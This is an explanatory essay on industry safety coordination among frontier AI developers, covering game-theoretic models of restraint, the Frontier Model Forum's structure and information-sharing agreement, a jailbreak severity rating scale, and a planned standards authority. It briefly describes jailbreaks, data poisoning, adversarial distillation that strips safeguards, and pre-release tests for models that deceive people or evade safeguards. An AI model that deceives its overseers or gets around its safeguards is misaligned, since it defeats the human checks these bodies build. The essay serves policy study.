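# Advisory coordination bodies among frontier AI developers

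## What an advisory coordination body is and how it can work without power

An advisory coordination body is a standing committee or organization of rival companies. It can recommend actions to its members, but it cannot order them to comply, or fine or expel them if they don't. Nuclear plant operators and chemical manufacturers set up industry bodies to coordinate safety long before AI companies did. In AI, the members are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. An early example is the Frontier Model Forum, which its founders described as a vehicle for discussion and action on AI safety across companies.

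These bodies advise developers on safety practices, the steps a developer takes to limit harm, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, reporting incidents, and sometimes delaying training or release. Most of these practices cost money. Some also weaken a developer's competitive position, because a company that holds back a finished model for two months gives its rivals two months to catch up or move ahead. Accepting that disadvantage is called restraint, and it is the hardest practice for rivals to coordinate.

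Competitors may want such a body because they face a collective action problem, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes. If one company spends less on safety in order to move faster, the others fall behind unless they do the same. Once they all have, the companies are in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. All of them would have preferred that nobody cut safety spending, though each had a reason to do it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that developers also share a reputation. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, so most of the harm from an accident would fall on its competitors. Meanwhile, the careless firm free rides on the good name that their caution earned.

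### Between a pledge and a regulator

The weakest form of coordination is a bare pledge, a text that companies endorse and then interpret alone. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia attended. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles have industry backing but do not aim to shape a future regulatory system. One of them gives developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Someone would have to decide what is proportionate for a particular model and a particular harm, and a pledge alone gives no one that job.

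The Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration of November 2026 by six governments and ten AI companies, is more specific. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not signed and that the means of enforcement were unclear. The call therefore has incomplete coverage (the share of relevant developers that belong to an arrangement).

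Self-regulatory organizations are at the strong end of the range of coordination bodies. They are run by industry and make and enforce rules for their members, often under a government agency. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies are exploring one modelled on the US body that oversees brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that they meant to proceed without government oversight. An industry body with no agency behind it has only the powers its members give it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that self-regulation can bind members, but not a provider that stays outside or someone who modifies a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are public.

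An advisory body falls between a pledge and a self-regulatory organization. Unlike a pledge, it has people who can turn a principle into a procedure, revise the procedure when models change, and notice who has dropped it, but it can't penalize members as a self-regulatory organization can. Members withhold that power partly because few companies want rivals ruling on their products, and partly because binding agreements among competitors to hold back raise antitrust concerns.

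### How members accept a recommendation

A recommendation takes effect only after ratification, the step by which members accept it. Members can ratify it jointly, by a vote that decides for everyone, or each company can adopt it separately. A company that adopts it separately usually adds it to its safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The accord between AI companies and the White House relies on company-by-company action. Each signatory forms an internal safety team, hires its own external auditor, and aims to have a committee of its board review compliance, according to the terms in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (December 2026).

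The two procedures give very different odds. Take a body with six members, the number that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) counted in the Frontier Model Forum. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All six accept with probability 0.8^6, or about 0.26. Exactly five accept with probability 6 × 0.8^5 × 0.2, or about 0.39, so at least five accept with probability 0.66. At least four accept with probability 0.90.

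A proposal that every member probably likes therefore fails about three times in four under a unanimity rule. If each company decides for itself whether to adopt it, 4.8 companies do so on average, but the chance that at least one stays out is still 0.74. How much a holdout matters depends on the subject. Reports of attacks are nearly as useful when five companies share them as when all six do, but if five companies delay their models, they may lose the market to the sixth.

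Independence is a strong assumption, because companies watch each other and some will accept only because others have. If they always decided alike, the chance of all six accepting would be 0.8, so the real chance is probably between 0.26 and 0.8.

Members also differ in how willing they are to agree. Suppose five members would each accept a draft with probability 0.95 and the sixth with probability 0.3. The probability of unanimity is then about 0.23. If the drafters make the other five certain to accept, it rises only to 0.30. If they soften the text until the sixth member's probability doubles to 0.6, it rises to 0.46. Anyone who wants unanimity will therefore spend most of their effort on the least willing member, and the text will move toward what that member can accept.

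The political scientist Underdal claimed that an international agreement needing the consent of every significant party will contain only what the least enthusiastic one accepts. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), find that this holds less widely than people assume. When European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants, Britain was the most reluctant. The others compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone and gave way. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled when unanimity was required and succeeded after the rule changed to majority voting. Compensation like that in the British case is conceivable in AI, since Askell and colleagues mention early access to the newest computing power as a possible reward for good conduct.

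Hovi and Sprinz also point out that when a measure is in force and continues by default, a unanimity rule lets the party that most favors it veto its repeal. A practice that companies adopted separately has no such protection, because each company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes.

Unlike a treaty conference, an advisory body can recommend something demanding by majority vote and let a reluctant company decline, because members do not have to follow what it publishes. Its advice can therefore be more demanding than a rule that requires unanimous agreement, but fewer companies will follow it.

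### Three tasks of different difficulty

Rivals might ask such a body to help them share information, agree on a common standard, or exercise restraint, and these tasks place quite different demands on it.

Sharing information often requires little sacrifice. If a company finds a new way to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, warning the others takes some staff time and may cause some embarrassment. The company also benefits from warning them if an accident at a rival would damage the whole industry. Members can still free ride by listening and never contributing, but a member that gives more than it gets usually loses little.

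Choosing a common standard can be a pure coordination problem. Suppose two firms each choose between two equally good formats for a safety test, X and Y. Their results are comparable only if they choose the same format. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B uses X | Firm B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A uses X** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
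| **Firm A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both firms use format X, neither gains by switching to Y alone, and the same is true in reverse, so nobody has to enforce the choice. Each firm only needs to know which format the other will pick, and a committee can solve that problem by naming one. Conventions for radio and air traffic are the usual examples of this kind of coordination. Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) warned against treating every problem of cooperation as one of cheating, since coordination games have very different properties.

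Agreement is harder when each firm prefers its own format, for example because it has already built tools for it. The firms still want a common format but disagree about which one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that almost every attempt at cooperation begins with this kind of disagreement and turns to enforcement only afterwards. In the paper's model, two parties each hold out for the deal they prefer, and the expected delay grows without limit as they care more about the future. Members have less reason to hold out over a standard they can drop next year than over one they expect to last, so it is easier to agree on. This may be part of why advisory bodies get started at all.

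Restraint usually has a different structure. Suppose each firm has a new model nearly ready and can either release it now or delay it for more safety work.

| | Firm B delays | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A releases** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If B delays, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so both release and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had delayed.

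In a single round, trusting B to delay gives A no reason to delay too. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will delay. A's expected payoff is 3p if it delays and 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, if it releases, so releasing is better for any value of p. In the coordination game, a firm should choose X if it thinks the other is more likely than not to choose X. A credible announcement therefore settles the choice of a test format but does not change the choice of a release date.

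Whether restraint has these payoffs is an empirical question. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but admit that this may be false, since later entrants can learn from the first firm's mistakes. If customers, courts or regulators punished a rushed release severely enough to reduce the payoff of 5 to less than 3, a firm that expected its rival to wait would want to wait too. The dilemma would then become a coordination problem, which advice could solve.

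### When restraint can sustain itself

Frontier developers release models year after year, so a firm that stops cooperating today can expect the others to respond. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma like this one, that expectation can give firms a reason to cooperate, but how strong a reason depends heavily on how soon anyone notices a breach.

R is what each firm earns per round when both delay (the reward, 3 in the table). T is what a firm earns in a round when it releases while the other delays (the temptation, 5). P is what each earns per round when both release (the punishment, 1). The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much one unit of payoff in the next round is worth to a firm today. It is low if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

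Now suppose each firm delays as long as it believes the other does. If one cheats, the other finds out after k rounds and from then on releases at once, forever. The number k is the detection lag. A firm that keeps its word earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cheats earns T for k rounds and P ever after:

T(1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)) + δ^k × P/(1 − δ)

The bracketed sum equals (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ), keeping one's word is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k × P. Rearranged, that is

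δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating on a cooperative rival, divided by the drop from the temptation payoff to the punishment payoff. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, it equals 2/4, or 0.5. If the rival notices after one round, δ must be at least 0.5. If the rival takes four rounds to notice, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84.

Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, with the detection lag as an explicit term. Economists who study price-fixing have also reached it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, finds that two firms can hold a price up if δ is at least 1/2, and that the threshold rises in the same way when cheating goes unanswered for several periods. The threshold also rises with the number of firms, reaching 0.83 for six in their basic model. Awkwardly,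 the conditions that let a cartel survive would also let a safety agreement survive, because the mathematics does not depend on what the firms are agreeing about.

A body with no power can change the outcome here by getting news to the firms sooner. If two firms have δ = 0.8 and the lag is four rounds, δ^4 is about 0.41, which is below 0.5, and restraint collapses. If a reporting scheme cuts the lag to three rounds, δ^3 is about 0.51, and restraint can hold. The rival delivers the punishment by ceasing to delay, which it will want to do anyway, since 1 is better than 0.

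Ivaldi and colleagues observe that deviations are easier to trace when trade associations publish figures for individual firms rather than only industry totals, and that even detailed figures help little if they arrive late. For AI, the lag will depend on the practice. Everyone sees a public release the same day, but a company that quietly shortens its internal testing might go unnoticed for months, and rivals may disagree about whether it broke the agreement. Mistaking bad luck for cheating also does harm. In the version of the price-fixing model where firms cannot tell the two apart, they have to fight occasional price wars even when no one has cheated, because a firm that always forgave would invite cheating.

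Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely, because both firms releasing forever is also a stable outcome of the repeated game. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* proposes a stricter threshold that also counts what a firm gets when it cooperates and the other does not (0 in the table). The threshold can be read as how patient a firm must be to cooperate if it gives its rival only even odds of cooperating. With these payoffs, the requirement becomes δ^k ≥ 0.6.

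| Detection lag k | Lowest δ at which restraint can hold | Lowest δ if the firm gives its rival even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 rounds | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 4 rounds | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 12 rounds | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Trust therefore matters again once the game repeats, so a body can still help by raising members' confidence in one another, even after it has dealt with detection.

There is some evidence that people respond to rivals in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose in each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but added to their risk of a setback at the end. Participants were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds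 about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. Those who were behind also tended to play Unsafe more, though that result was significant in only one of the two main specifications. I would treat the experiment as a hint, because these patterns came from exploratory analyses after the pre-registered hypotheses had failed, and the subjects were individuals, not company boards.

 

Punishment deters a firm only if it expects to still face its rival when the punishment comes, so the argument weakens if one firm expects to win the race outright. Ivaldi and colleagues work out a case in which, in each period, there is a probability ρ that one of two firms makes a breakthrough and drives the other from the market. The threshold for δ then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.25 it is 0.67, and at ρ = 0.5 it reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough. If detection also lags by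 four rounds, then with the payoffs above, a breakthrough probability of about 0.16 per round rules cooperation out.

Even that calculation favors cooperation, because it assumes that both firms have the same chance of the breakthrough and that cheating does not improve it. A company that thinks skipping a delay will win it the race has more to gain from cheating and less to fear from retaliation. Askell and colleagues add that if AI develops very fast, the contest is more like a single round than a long series. They also cite work suggesting that a front-runner with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. A secure leader may well hold back, then, but mainly because it loses little by waiting rather than because it fears retaliation.

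### The channels through which advice can act

Faster detection is one way for a powerless body to matter. Advice has five broader channels, and a body may use several at once.

An advisory body can supply a shared reference point, which is all that a coordination problem requires. In a dilemma, the reference point only establishes what counts as a breach, so that a company and its rivals do not argue afterwards about whether "adequate testing" took place. Fearon thinks that repeated negotiation inside one institution also creates precedents that make the next agreement easier to reach. Keohane had argued more generally in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can cooperate without a dominant power to compel them, and that standing arrangements help them do it.

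An advisory body can also influence developers by pooling information. Each developer sees only its own incidents and near misses, and a pattern may show up only when several companies combine theirs. This can change behavior without bargaining, since a company that learns of a real weakness in its own model already has reasons to fix it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that very few details are public about how members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how well this works in AI.

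Comparison among peers works through reputation. Executives who would ignore a general recommendation may dislike hearing, in front of their competitors, that their company is the only one not following it. The body therefore needs to share each company's results, at least among its members, because an industry average doesn't show which companies are behind.

Advice can also strengthen safety staff inside a company. The payoff tables treat each firm as a single player, but people within real companies disagree. A safety team that wants another month of testing has to argue with colleagues who have a launch date to meet, and "our competitors don't do this" is a strong objection. That objection is much weaker when competitors helped write the recommendation to do the testing. This effect is plausible but hard to measure because the arguments happen in private.

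The last channel is adoption by regulators or insurers. It brings outside backing, meaning pressure to comply that comes from a regulator, court, insurer or customer rather than the body itself. The Frontier Model Forum said at its founding that it wanted to contribute to government and multilateral initiatives, including the work of the G7 and the OECD. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a different route, in which developers must carry insurance and the insurer becomes the central body for the industry's self-regulation. An insurer could make a recommended practice a condition of cover, so a company that ignored the advice could lose its cover. However, members who expect a regulator to turn their recommendation into law have a strong reason to fight over its wording, and the least willing member has the strongest reason.

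## The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies could already meet in an older and broader organization, the Partnership on AI, which includes academics and civil society groups as well as companies. In the autumn of 2023 it formed a Policy Steering Committee on AI governance. The 19 inaugural members named in the Partnership's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* include people from Microsoft, Apple, Mastercard, the BBC, the OECD and the Gates Foundation. The Partnership wanted a wide range of views and some constructive disagreement. But the committee is a poor place for rivals to agree on how to test their models. It advises the Partnership, which in turn tries to inform companies and policymakers, and only one member, from Microsoft, worked for a company that now belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

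### What the founders promised

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023 and opened it only to companies developing frontier AI models. TIME reported that the four had already agreed to some safeguards at the White House's urging, but each company in the United States still policed its own AI as it saw fit.

In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders said that in the first year they would identify best practices, support safety research, and create secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. The research would begin with a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. The founders also promised a charter, funding, an executive board and, within months, an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds.

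The founders kept many of these promises. By October 2023 the Forum had an executive director, Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution. The Decoder reported that the founders and several philanthropic partners were also committing more than $10 million to a research fund. The Forum has published steadily since then, and its *Publications* list has 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. The information-sharing arrangement was not in place until March 2025, and governments are still not part of it.

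The Frontier Model Forum's plan for an advisory board seems to have lapsed. On its *Our mission* page in 2024, the Forum still promised a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society. The current page doesn't mention one, and the Forum's list of announcements up to July 2026 includes no appointments to one.

The public library hasn't appeared in the form the founders described either. The Forum has helped pay for tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but it withholds some material because publishing it could help an attacker. That reason is fair, though the founders could probably have foreseen it. They also wanted to support uses of AI against climate change and cancer, which is no longer one of the Forum's core mandates. Dropping this aim probably did no harm, since it had little to do with safety.

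### Who runs it, who pays and who belongs

Meserole leads the Forum, and an operating board of company representatives oversees it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each of the six member companies. Four have policy or global affairs in their job titles, such as OpenAI's head of national security policy. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon's cloud business. Judging by these titles, few if any of them decide when a model ships, so a board member who favors a burdensome practice still has to persuade colleagues at their own company.

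Member fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. If all six companies paid equal shares, each would have paid $500,000 in the second year. The Forum spent between 55% and 61% of its budget on programs. That is enough for a small staff to convene experts and write reports, but it would hardly pay for inspectors inside six companies. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization under US tax law, a category that includes trade associations, but it has a policy against lobbying.

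To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a developer some months behind the leaders can qualify. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support outside research. They commit to at least three years of funding.

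One membership criterion requires an applicant to have a safety review process that may lead it to delay or suspend a model's deployment. The applicant must show that the process exists, but not that it has ever delayed a deployment. The published criteria include no later check on members and no way to remove a member that stops meeting them.

In May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining its four founders, and these six are still its only members. All are American, so the Forum includes no Chinese developers. This gap can make the members' own safeguards less effective. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) warned about "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one in breach of the provider's terms. The new model gains the stronger model's capabilities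 but not its safeguards, so a model distilled from a member's could lack a protection even if all six members had adopted it.

### How a recommendation comes about

Much of the Forum's advice begins in working groups. In biosafety, for example, the Forum held bi-monthly meetings of experts from inside and outside the member companies on threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. Those meetings informed three issue briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. One brief sorts biosafety test results into those a developer should make public, those it should disclose only to trusted experts, and those it should keep private. Another describes the point at which a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

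Experts review the Frontier Model Forum's publications on cyber threats before release because a careless one could help attackers, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page. The Forum sometimes follows its briefs with longer technical reports. It also sends its views to US agencies and filed five public comments between September 2024 and March 2026. An agency could include a Forum recommendation in its own guidance, which would give the advice outside backing.

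The Forum presents its briefs as guidance and has not described a vote or any other formal step by which members ratify them after publication. Each company decides whether to put the advice into its safety framework, and it doesn't have to announce its decision or explain a refusal.

This spares the Forum from having to reach unanimity, but it gives up most of the influence that comparison among peers could bring, at least in public. Its April 2025 technical report on testing for dangerous capabilities draws mainly on members' practices, but the Forum presents it as a view of the whole field rather than of any one company's method. Readers therefore can't tell which members do what, and no executive has to explain why their company is the exception. Members may compare themselves more frankly in private.

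### Whether members changed their frameworks

The Forum's advice on safety frameworks is the easiest to trace. In November 2024 the Forum published a brief on the components a framework should have. By February 2026 every member had published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Besides tying safeguards to capabilities, such frameworks commonly identify the main risks and provide for tests of what a model can do.

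The dates suggest that the members were not following the brief when they wrote their frameworks. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, more than a year before the brief. The Forum describes the common components as in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

Forum membership is most likely to have influenced Amazon and Meta, because the Forum requires members to publish guidelines on risk. But both joined in the same week as the Seoul pledge, so the timing cannot show whether membership or the pledge influenced them.

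The technical reports also mostly record what members were already doing. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) "outlines current approaches" and leaves some difficult questions open, including what baseline to use when judging risk. A company revising its framework can still borrow from the reports, but they don't show a member changing a threshold because the Forum recommended it.

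A more recent case, a scale for rating jailbreaks, began with a member and reached the Forum later. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique for getting a model past its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model under pressure from the US government, days after launching it. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, Amazon had supposedly found a jailbreak, but a week later it was still unclear to outsiders how severe it was, or whether it was a jailbreak at all. By then, according to a Politico report that Transformer quoted, Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for assessing future jailbreaks.

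Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic restored the model and published a draft severity scale in early July. In November the Forum released its own scale, whose four categories closely match those in Anthropic's draft.

| What the draft measures | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | Forum's version 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |
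| How many kinds of target or attack it works for | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily attackers can obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

In Anthropic's draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on each of the four criteria and uses a formula to combine the scores into a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the final level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, its level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

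Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would now rate 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the Forum's jailbreak rating scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Five members supplied supportive statements for the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed to the work, but none of the five committed to using the scale. The announcement includes no statement from Meta. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026, so it is too early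 to expect the scale in any developer's safety framework.

The Forum has a reasonable chance of agreeing on a scale, because the task is much like agreeing on a test format. Competitors may also find it easier to adopt a scale from a joint body than one from Anthropic alone.

The original impetus, though, seems to have come from government. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* contrasts Anthropic's open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks with its locked-down program for chemical, biological and nuclear ones. It attributes the difference to stronger outside pressure on Anthropic over cyber, not to cyber being the graver risk.

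### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that began in late 2023. The money came from the four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. In November 2025 a second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

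The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund at first. The institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. This brought grant decisions closer to the companies whose models the grantees may test.

For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, used some of the money to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether a model can give practical help when an experiment with viruses goes wrong. The test has 322 questions, some with micrographs and photographs, and company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Nemesys Insights used some of the money to develop a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. As of the annual report, the set's release was awaiting a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous.

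Tests like these may improve safety frameworks more than another brief on thresholds would, because a threshold is of little use until someone can measure whether a model has crossed it. But by the end of 2025 the Forum had allocated more than $10 million of the fund's $12 million, and it was reserving the rest for narrow projects on urgent problems.

### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. This is the closest the Forum has publicly come to joint ratification. Sharing information is the least demanding task that rivals might take on together, but it is still voluntary under the agreement.

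The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation, in which the Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the scope and arrange legal protection. The Forum also tried some simpler exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, it helped notify researchers at the other companies.

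The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its behavior. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with what a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to steal, enter or manipulate a model, including information about who is behind them and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

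Suppose a security team at one member company discovers a jailbreak that gets models to help with cyberattacks. The team first checks that the discovery falls into one of the three categories. It then decides whether to share the discovery, since the Forum's account includes no requirement to do so. If the team shares it, it sends the details through the Forum's confidential channel to specialists at other member companies, who can test their own models for the same weakness and repair it.

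Several measures protect members that share information. Only members take part, and the Forum has built legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Recipients may use what they learn only for a fixed list of purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, all related to safety or security, including detecting threats, improving safeguards, testing models and training them to close known safety gaps. The channel is also separate from any legal duty to report incidents. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the Forum noted that it is not involved in mandatory reporting.

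These protections matter most for capabilities of concern, because a warning about what a new model can do may also show competitors how far ahead its developer is. Recipients are not allowed to use that knowledge to plan a product, but this rule is hard to enforce because people can't forget what they have read. A cautious company might therefore share jailbreaks freely and say much less about capabilities.

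In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, from security flaws and collections of jailbreaks to improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

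These claims are encouraging, but outsiders can't check them. The agreement's text is not public, and the Forum has not published how many warnings members sent, who sent them, how quickly they arrived or what anyone fixed as a result. One company could be supplying all the warnings to the other five. Outsiders also can't see whether every member receives every warning, or what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information. In the Fable 5 affair, for example, if Amazon did find a jailbreak in Anthropic's model, the agreement covers that kind of discovery, but it isn't publicly known whether the Forum's channel played any part.

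The agreement's three categories also cover only dangers from models or attackers. None covers whether members keep to agreed safety practices, so a company that quietly halved its testing time would have nothing to report. Better statistics would not remove this limit, and the agreement therefore does little to shorten the detection lag.

The Forum wants more companies to take part. In February 2026 it planned a trial with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring ways to share information with governments. Meserole told Congress in June that companies needed clearer guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law.

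### Run by its members, without sanctions

The Forum is open to the obvious criticism that the companies it advises also fund and oversee it. It has no published power to penalize a member that ignores its advice, and a board of company representatives has little reason to embarrass a member. The advisory board might have given outsiders a regular view of the Forum's work and some standing to complain. Without it, the public depends on what members choose to disclose.

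The Forum responds in its May 2026 brief that information sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. If taking part could trigger a duty to report to the authorities, companies would sensibly share less. Meserole also argues that building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions.

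This argument is persuasive for a new jailbreak, because the security team that finds it needs to warn its counterparts quickly and will hesitate if the warning might become evidence against its own company. But in its own brief, the Forum treats voluntary sharing and formal incident reporting as separate tools that can work side by side. Its argument is therefore a good reason to keep penalties out of the sharing channel, but a much weaker reason to have no penalties anywhere. Trust doesn't require so much secrecy either. The Forum could publish the number of warnings each year and the typical time to fix a flaw without revealing the flaws themselves.

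The answer also has little bearing on restraint, because companies can't learn when their rivals will release a model by confidentially exchanging jailbreaks. Three of the Forum's six members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, seem to want something stronger for at least some of this work. They plan to create a self-regulatory body that would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

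## The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a proposal for a much stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a self-regulatory organization under US government oversight that could eventually keep a dangerous model off the American market. The version Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by September has no government backing, and it isn't publicly known whether it could penalize anyone.

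The authority still seems to be only a plan. The Information reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed in October that the authority had already launched, but as of early December no company statement or major news report appears to confirm that.

### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis was Google DeepMind's chief executive when he published the idea. He stepped down in August and is now its chair, and The National reports that he will devote more time to policy.

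In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argued that commercial and geopolitical competition was advancing AI faster than anyone could understand it. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body to test the most capable models. Industry would probably provide most of the money, since the body would need excellent technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. A budget the size of the Frontier Model Forum's would cover little of either.

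The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis went further and described a board with an independent majority. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, would sit beside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

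A model would go through the system in roughly this order:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. A model that reaches them counts as frontier-class, and its developer counts as a frontier lab.
2. The lab voluntarily shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Labs, which are government research centers, to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It may also look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
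4. After release, the lab and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities that turn up.

Labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that no lab could train a model to pass them. It would also replace tests that had become too easy, perhaps every quarter at first.

Hassabis wrote that once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", the government could quickly make it formal, and a frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough, but did not say how the decision would be made.

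The voluntary stage would require very little of companies. Thirty days is a maximum, and a company that shares its model while preparing the launch may not lose any time. If the model does badly, the company can still release it. A mandatory test could delay a finished model for months, so companies that accept the voluntary stage have not shown that they would accept the mandatory one. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide that the procedure was robust enough to become compulsory. If the labs had a say, they could keep putting it off.

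The idea served the companies' own interests, because a test with known rules is easier to plan around than a sudden order. After an export-control order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company negotiated for about two and a half weeks with no established procedure. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call". However, TechCentral pointed out that the proposal would leave the government's export-control powers intact, so a determined administration could still act outside the agreed procedure.

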